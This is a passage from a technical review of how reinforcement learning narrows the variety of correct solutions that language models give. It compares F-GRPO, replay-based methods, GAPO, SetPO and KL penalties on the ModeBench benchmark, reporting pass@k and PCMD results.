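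The first term is the chance that no response uses the rare solution. The other two remove the groups that provide no signal because every response is correct in the common way or every response is wrong. The table shows the result for a problem with μ at 80% and τ at 2%.

| Group size | Mixed results, so a signal | Rare solution missed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 96% | 31% |
| 4 | 59% | 92% | 55% |
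| 8 | 83% | 85% | 71% |
| 16 | 97% | 72% | 71% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 52% | 52% |
| 64 | 100% | 27% | 27% |

Medium groups are the riskiest because they nearly always produce an update but still tend to miss the rare solution. Large groups usually include it, and very small groups are less risky only because they produce updates less often. When a group of two does produce an update, it misses the rare solution about 97% of the time, compared with 86% for a group of eight.

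Failing to sample a solution does harm if the update also lowers its probability. The analysis in *F-GRPO* includes a term that directly lowers the probability of every unsampled response when the sampled ones earn enough reward, but this term vanishes in GRPO because the advantages in a group sum to zero. Still, probabilities must sum to one, so an unsampled solution loses probability when common correct answers gain it and gains probability when errors lose it. On an easy problem, the common answer starts out far more probable than any error, so the first effect is stronger and the unsampled solution becomes less likely.

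The remedy multiplies every advantage in a group by

$$g = (1-\hat\mu)^{\gamma}$$

where μ̂ is the fraction of correct responses in the group. With γ at 1, a group with seven correct responses out of eight keeps an eighth of its usual weight, and one with a single correct response keeps seven eighths. The factor is the same for every response to a problem, so F-GRPO never favours a rare solution over a common one. It slows the concentration on easy problems but does nothing to reverse it.

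The next table gives average scores in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B on six mathematics benchmarks. The last column shows how much the negative log-likelihood per token rose during training for 1,263 correct solutions that the starting model could produce, but only with very low probability. A higher number means that training reduced the probability of these solutions more.

| Method | Group size | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Loss of rare solutions |
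|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |
| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 | 0.46 |

Plain GRPO follows the predicted pattern, with the lowest pass@256 and the greatest loss of rare solutions at the middle group size. But three sizes are few, and the theory doesn't determine in advance which sizes count as medium, because that depends on μ and τ, which change during training. He et al. saw pass@k fall with groups of 32, although that size performed well here.

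F-GRPO matched GRPO's pass@256 with a quarter of the sampling. Applying the same weighting to GRPO and two of its variants on three models raised pass@256 in all nine combinations, by an average of 3.5 points and a minimum of 0.1. The changes in pass@1 are harder to interpret, because the developers chose γ using pass@1 on these same benchmarks.

A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 did even better at pass@256, with 72.0%, but its pass@1 was lower, at 37.2%. Yue and colleagues found that a penalty of the same size did not help at large k. The two results suggest that the penalty's effect depends on the rest of the training recipe.

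### What the methods count as different, and what pass@k can show

The methods in this table can all improve pass@k, but they respond to different kinds of variety.

| Method | What it compares | What can look rare by mistake | Effect if every response is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikeliness reward | Probability rank of the whole response | Long or oddly worded versions of a common solution | None, because training skips the group |
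| DS-GRPO | Probability of the whole response | The same | A bonus for all, largest for the least probable |
| DRA-GRPO | Embeddings | Unusual wording or layout | Small differences become full-sized advantages |
| Uniqueness-aware | Strategy clusters from a judge | Solutions that the judge puts in the wrong cluster | None |
| F-GRPO | Nothing within a problem | – | None |

Because pass@k depends only on how often a model is right, a higher score does not show that the model uses more methods. Suppose a model knows one method for a hard problem, and training raises its success rate from 0.2% to 1%. Pass@256 rises from 40% to 92%, even though the model still uses only that method.

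*SPS* (2026) proposes another method for preserving exploration. It calls pass@k "only an indirect proxy" for exploration and adds a measure of similarity between responses. Higher single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) can even accompany less variety. In the GSM8K experiment in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, GRPO had higher pass@1 than the other method, but its correct solutions were less varied in wording.

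A fairer test holds the number of correct solutions constant, so that a more accurate model gains no advantage from having more of them to count. *The Illusion of Diversity* does this when comparing GRPO with another training method, VEPO. It keeps the 441 MATH-500 problems on which both models produced at least eight correct responses out of 32, draws exactly eight from each model, removes the final answers and groups the remaining reasoning by strategy. It repeats the draw 10,000 times to average out chance differences between draws. The test leaves out the other 59 problems, where a rare method is most likely to decide whether the model finds any solution.

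## ModeBench: reweighting compared with replay

Embedding models and judges can be wrong about which solutions differ. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid this problem with ModeBench, a benchmark in which the program that checks an answer also identifies which solution it is. They used it to compare several forms of reweighting with replay, which stores one correct example of each solution and keeps training the model on it. On average, replay kept more solutions in use than any reweighting method they tested. But they did not test division by frequency or tune the competing methods for these tasks.

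### Five tasks and a measure of variety

ModeBench has five domains, each with 384 training problems and 128 test problems at every difficulty level used for training. The solution counts below are averages for the easiest level.

- In Graph, the model fills in the missing colours of a partly coloured network so that no two connected points match. Each colouring is a solution, and there are about 6 per problem.
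- In Countdown, it combines given numbers into an expression that reaches a target. Expressions that differ only in the order of terms count as one, which leaves about 5.
- In Python, it writes a one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers, other than 1 and the number itself. The solution is the list of divisors, and there are about 229.
- In MathIR, it solves an equation by choosing operations from a menu. The solution is the series of intermediate equations, with 5 known per problem.
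- In PantryPlan, it picks ingredients for a snack within limits on weight, energy and nutrients. Each workable set of ingredients is a solution, and there are about 18.

One Python problem gives the numbers 18, 82, 91 and 93. They have 4, 2, 2 and 2 suitable divisors, so there are 32 solutions. One MathIR problem is x/2 − 9 = −1, which the model can solve by adding 9 and then doubling, or by doubling and then adding 18.

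The measure of variety is the chance that two correct responses to the same problem give different solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues call it pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD):

$$\text{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

Here q_c is the share of correct responses that give solution c. If two solutions have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, two correct responses match with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so PCMD is 0.18. PCMD is 0.5 for two equally common solutions and 0 for a single solution. 1/(1 − PCMD) converts the score into an equivalent number of equally common solutions, about 1.2 for the 0.9 and 0.1 split.

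Unlike pass@k, PCMD does not rise just because a model is right more often. It can only be computed for problems with at least two correct responses, so two models' averages can cover different problems. It is also insensitive to rare solutions. A solution with a 1% share raises PCMD from 0 to only 0.02, even though repeated sampling would often find it.

### Fewer solutions after training

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each domain with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, an algorithm that gives correct responses more weight when few in the group are correct. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After Dr. GRPO, that number was as low as 22.

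The smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B lost 98% to 99% of its additional solutions (those beyond the first in eight attempts). Its single-attempt accuracy rose in every domain under Dr. GRPO, but its pass@8, the chance of finding at least one correct answer in eight attempts, fell by 13 points on Graph and 38 points on PantryPlan.

Some of these runs look more like failed training than a settled preference among good answers. On Python, the small model ended up giving eight identical responses to each problem. Only 1.5% of its training groups contained both correct and incorrect responses, so Dr. GRPO had almost no training signal.

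### Hosted models give few solutions, for unknown reasons

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven leading models of mid-2026 through their providers' services. Average PCMD ranged from 0.14 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.32 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.5 equally common solutions. On the third level of Graph, all 1,024 responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were correct, but 95.1% of pairs of responses to the same problem gave the same colouring. Equal use of every colouring would have produced about 19%.

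More attempts helped little. With 512 responses per Python problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found an average of 3.8 of about 222 solutions at the first level and 1.3 of about 355 at the third.

These figures describe only finished models, so they cannot show that reinforcement learning caused the concentration. Separating its effect from those of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning would require a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. In Olmo 3's reasoning line, supervised fine-tuning alone removed most of the variety in meaning.

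The prompts also ask for exactly one answer, so a model that always gives the same correct one is following instructions. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed the solving hints from the MathIR prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol produced about 0.9 more solutions per eight correct responses. Switching off explicit reasoning raised the PCMD of xAI's Grok 4.3 from 0.15 to 0.36 but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.23 to 0.15.

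### How replay works

Replay keeps a small store of examples for each training problem. When the model first finds a new solution, the program saves one response that gives it, up to 16 solutions per problem. Later copies of the same solution change nothing. At each update, the method also takes the next problem that has stored examples and minimises

$$L_{\text{replay}} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{c\in B}\frac{\log \pi_\theta(e_c\mid x)}{|e_c|}$$

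where B is the set of stored solutions, e_c the example for solution c and |e_c| its length in tokens. This makes every stored example more probable, with equal weight for each solution however often the model found it. Added to Dr. GRPO, the method is called Re:Dr, and added to MaxRL, Re:Max.

Replay resembles expert iteration, which also fine-tunes on distinct correct responses and caused only a mild drift towards one format in *Echo Chamber*. Unlike expert iteration, replay runs alongside ordinary reinforcement learning and does not restart from the original model.

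Reweighting can act only on solutions in the current group. Suppose a problem has four known solutions and the share of one has fallen to 0.1%. It appears in only 1.6% of groups of 16. When it does appear, dividing by its frequency in the group multiplies its reward by 16, although its true rarity would call for a factor of 1,000. Replay needs no new sample. In a model with one logit per solution, it pushes up the logit of a stored solution in proportion to

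$$\frac{1}{k}-\pi_b$$

where k is the number of stored solutions and π_b the solution's current probability. For this rare solution, the push is 0.25 − 0.001, close to its maximum. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that in this simple model, no stored solution's probability can fall to zero. Replay cannot help with solutions the model has never found.

In the experiments, the replay term for a whole store has a tenth of the weight of a single success in an otherwise failed group. It can still have a large effect, because it provides a signal when all 16 fresh responses get the same reward. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, this happened in about 84% of groups under Dr. GRPO.

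### What replay preserved

Replay raised average pass@8 and PCMD at all three main model sizes. The table shows the gains over the same algorithm without replay, averaged over the domains, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Re:Dr, pass@8 | Re:Dr, PCMD | Re:Max, pass@8 | Re:Max, PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.34 | +0.29 | +0.31 | +0.30 |
| Falcon3-1B | +0.44 | +0.27 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
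| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.28 | +0.13 | +0.15 | +0.09 |

The gain in PCMD was smallest on MathIR, where the small model rarely found a second solution to store. In single runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, Re:Max greatly improved accuracy on Graph and MathIR but made little difference on PantryPlan, where the untrained model already had a pass@8 of 0.88.

Much of replay's benefit came from practising even one past success per problem. When d'Aliberti and colleagues stored only the first solution to each problem, average pass@8 on the smallest model rose from 0.44 to 0.71, compared with 0.80 for full replay. This version also achieved 58% of full replay's gain in PCMD. Practising one success may keep the model from producing the repetitive output that stopped learning on Python.

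Another test compared weighting stored solutions equally with weighting them by how often the model produced them in fresh samples. Equal weights preserved 0.32 more additional solutions per problem, with no detectable difference in pass@8. Dividing the frequency weights by frequency gives equal weights, so this result supports the idea behind inverse-frequency scaling, although the test applied it to stored examples rather than rewards.

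Lochab and colleagues argued that a varied policy is more robust when some answers become unusable. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested this by removing an option from each task, such as a colour or an ingredient. The chance that at least one of four correct responses to the original task still worked was 20 points higher with Re:Dr on Graph and 10 points higher on PantryPlan, but almost unchanged on MathIR.

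### GAPO and SetPO

Two of the methods that d'Aliberti and colleagues compared with replay reward variety within the current group. Group-Aware Policy Optimization (GAPO), from Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, is the closest of them to dividing reward by frequency. It subtracts the frequency instead:

$$r_i = 1-\left(f_i-\frac{1}{L}\right)$$

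Here f_i is the fraction of valid responses in the group that give the same answer as response i, and L is the number of valid answers. Invalid responses get −1. Suppose a question has four valid answers, and in a group of eight, six responses give answer A, one gives answer B and one is invalid. The advantages under GAPO and under division by frequency are:

| Response | GAPO | Division by frequency |
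|---|---|---|
| A (6) | +0.16 | −0.29 |
| B (1) | +1.46 | +2.60 |
| Invalid (1) | −2.39 | −0.87 |

GAPO favours the rare answer less and punishes the invalid one more. Here, it also leaves the common valid answer with a positive advantage.

Anschel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to pick one item from a list. The models then chose almost evenly from lists on new subjects, and also gave more varied answers to questions without a list. Asked 500 times to name something in a category, such as a city, the 32-billion-parameter model gave 147 different answers on average, up from 24 before training. On a sample of GSM8K problems, its score fell from 83.5% to 77.2% under strict answer matching but rose from 86.5% to 90.5% under flexible matching. This suggests that the layout of its answers changed more than its arithmetic. The reward treats all valid answers as equally good, which Anschel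 and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

They also argue that a reward based on the whole group leaves GRPO's update unbiased, which the proof by Gao and colleagues contradicts. A response that repeats a common answer also lowers the group mean, so it escapes part of its penalty. For a penalty that compares pairs of responses, GRPO keeps this fraction of the intended weight in groups of K:

$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}$$

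The fraction is zero for groups of two, 43% for eight and 47% for 16. Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of opinion in national surveys. With groups of eight, the squared error was 0.20 before training, 0.18 after GRPO and 0.08 after their corrected method. The loss of weight matters less in ModeBench because all correct answers earn the same reward, so even a weakened penalty should eventually balance them.

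In *SetPO*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead add a bonus directly to each response's advantage, so subtracting the group mean does not cancel any of it. They use an embedding model to measure how similar the responses are, and calculate the variety of the whole group from this. Each response's bonus is the variety of the whole group minus the variety without that response. In a group of four with three identical responses and one completely different, the different one gets +0.31 and each of the others −0.11. In a group of 16 with one different response, that response gets only +0.08. SetPO gives the bonus to wrong responses as well as correct ones.

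Adding SetPO to GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks from 47.2% to 52.8%. Adding it to DAPO, a stronger variant of GRPO, raised the average from 51.7% to 53.8%.

### The head-to-head comparison

d'Aliberti and colleagues compared these methods on the first level of ModeBench with Qwen2.5-0.5B, groups of 16 and five random seeds. They also included UCPO, which gives larger advantages to improbable correct responses, and two methods that use past successes. RLEP replays them without balancing the solutions, and Semantic-MaxEnt gives a bonus to solutions that have been rare so far. The table shows average differences from Dr. GRPO. The pass@8 averages cover all five domains, and the PCMD averages cover only those where both models gave enough correct responses to measure it.

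| Method | Pass@8 | PCMD |
|---|---|---|
| Re:Max | +0.358 | +0.320 |
| Re:Dr | +0.337 | +0.294 |
| GAPO | +0.084 | +0.225 |
| SetPO | +0.143 | +0.066 |
| MaxRL | +0.051 | +0.020 |
| RLEP | +0.066 | +0.009 |
| UCPO | +0.043 | +0.009 |
| Semantic-MaxEnt | +0.045 | +0.006 |
| GRPO | +0.034 | +0.002 |
| Untrained model | −0.067 | +0.242 |

GAPO's substantial average gain in PCMD comes almost entirely from PantryPlan (+0.65), Countdown (+0.34) and Graph (+0.13). It gained nothing on Python and MathIR. Once every correct response in a group gives the same solution, GAPO has no rarer one to favour. SetPO's largest gain in PCMD was also on PantryPlan (+0.27). The other methods added almost no variety on average, though some, such as UCPO on Countdown, improved accuracy in one domain.

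The shortage of mixed groups may explain why UCPO did so little, since it has no effect when every response is correct. GAPO still favours rare solutions in all-correct groups. SetPO gives a signal even when every response is wrong, which may be how it raised pass@8 on Python from 0.34 to 0.83. But its embeddings may not suit some of these tasks. A PantryPlan answer is a string of six digits, and the similarity between two strings may have little to do with the ingredients they select.

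According to the appendix, d'Aliberti and colleagues used one configuration for each competing method and did not search for better settings on ModeBench. They did tune plain Dr. GRPO separately for each domain, and replay still led by a wide margin in the two domains they report, Graph and PantryPlan. But a single setting is weak evidence about reweighting, since changing only the group size and floor more than doubled IPS-GRPO's recovery rate in the HypoSpace experiments.

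d'Aliberti and colleagues cite Sinha and colleagues' theory of collapse but do not test their remedy, IPS-GRPO, or ARM's scaling factor. The result for GAPO does not show how division by frequency would have performed, because the two methods can assign advantages of opposite sign to the same response. Both would fail in the same way, however, once a solution stopped appearing in the samples.

RLEP was also at a disadvantage because its fixed store of past successes held barely more than one solution per problem. When d'Aliberti and colleagues let the store grow during training, RLEP's PCMD gain rose to 0.13, about a third of Re:Dr's gain in the same comparison.

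The full comparison covers one very small model on synthetic puzzles with short answers. The training prompts forbid explanations, so every response in a domain has the same format, and ModeBench measures the loss of solutions, not of formats.

Replay could store one correct response per format, but this would create two new problems. A direct answer to a multiple-choice question can be right by luck, and replay would then train the model on it as often as on a long chain of thought that is always right, whereas ARM's factor balances formats in proportion to their accuracy. Replaying a stored direct answer, such as 408 for 17 × 24, could also teach the model that answer without making it better at answering other questions directly.

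On ordinary mathematics benchmarks, where the checker sees only the final answer, replay can store just one solution per problem. It still reversed part of the drop in pass@32 caused by Dr. GRPO. On the AMC 2023 competition problems, pass@32 was 87.5% before training, 76.7% after Dr. GRPO and 85.0% with replay (Re:Dr). MaxRL also reached 85.0% without replay, and adding replay to it did not change that score.

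### Remedies that leave the reward for correctness alone

A strong KL penalty is the simplest rival to replay. d'Aliberti and colleagues tried coefficients from 0.001 to 0.3 on Qwen2.5-0.5B. On PantryPlan, where the starting model's PCMD was already 0.91, the strongest penalty did better than replay on both measures. On MathIR, it preserved slightly more variety but prevented most of the gain in accuracy:

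| | Pass@8 | PCMD |
|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan, KL coefficient 0.3 | 0.825 | 0.931 |
| PantryPlan, Re:Dr | 0.797 | 0.557 |
| MathIR, KL coefficient 0.3 | 0.207 | 0.099 |
| MathIR, Re:Dr | 0.816 | 0.039 |

The penalty also did better on Python, but on Graph no coefficient matched replay's combination of accuracy and variety. This fits the formula for the optimum with a KL penalty, in which equally rewarded answers keep their original proportions. The penalty therefore works well when the starting model's answers are varied and the model does not have to change much to become accurate.

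Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* for a choice among several equally good actions and one bad one. Training with the penalty cannot make the model use the good actions more evenly than it did at the start. Developers who want more variety therefore have to add it before reinforcement learning.

Dang and colleagues do this by averaging the parameters of two checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning:

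$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}w_{\text{early}} + \tfrac{1}{2}w_{\text{late}}$$

When Google's Gemma 2 2B was fine-tuned on grade-school problems, its late checkpoint had better pass@1, but its early checkpoint had better pass@k. The averaged model kept the higher pass@1 of late training and recovered most of the lost pass@k. When majority voting or a reward model picked the answer, the averaged model scored 5% to 7% higher than the late checkpoint on MATH-500. GRPO also reached higher pass@1 with less data when it started from the averaged model.

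Averaging needs no labels for solutions and no extra compute when the model is in use. But it only repairs the model before reinforcement learning, which can still narrow the outputs. Dang and colleagues judge the averaged model mainly by its accuracy over repeated attempts, which doesn't show whether it uses more methods. They also don't test whether averaging preserves several formats from a cold start.

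Developers can also combine the answers of two finished models, because different models often settle on different solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues compared four responses from each of two hosted models with eight responses from one. All 21 pairs gave more distinct solutions than the average of their two members, by 0.12 to 0.27 per problem, but only ten gave more than their more varied member did alone.
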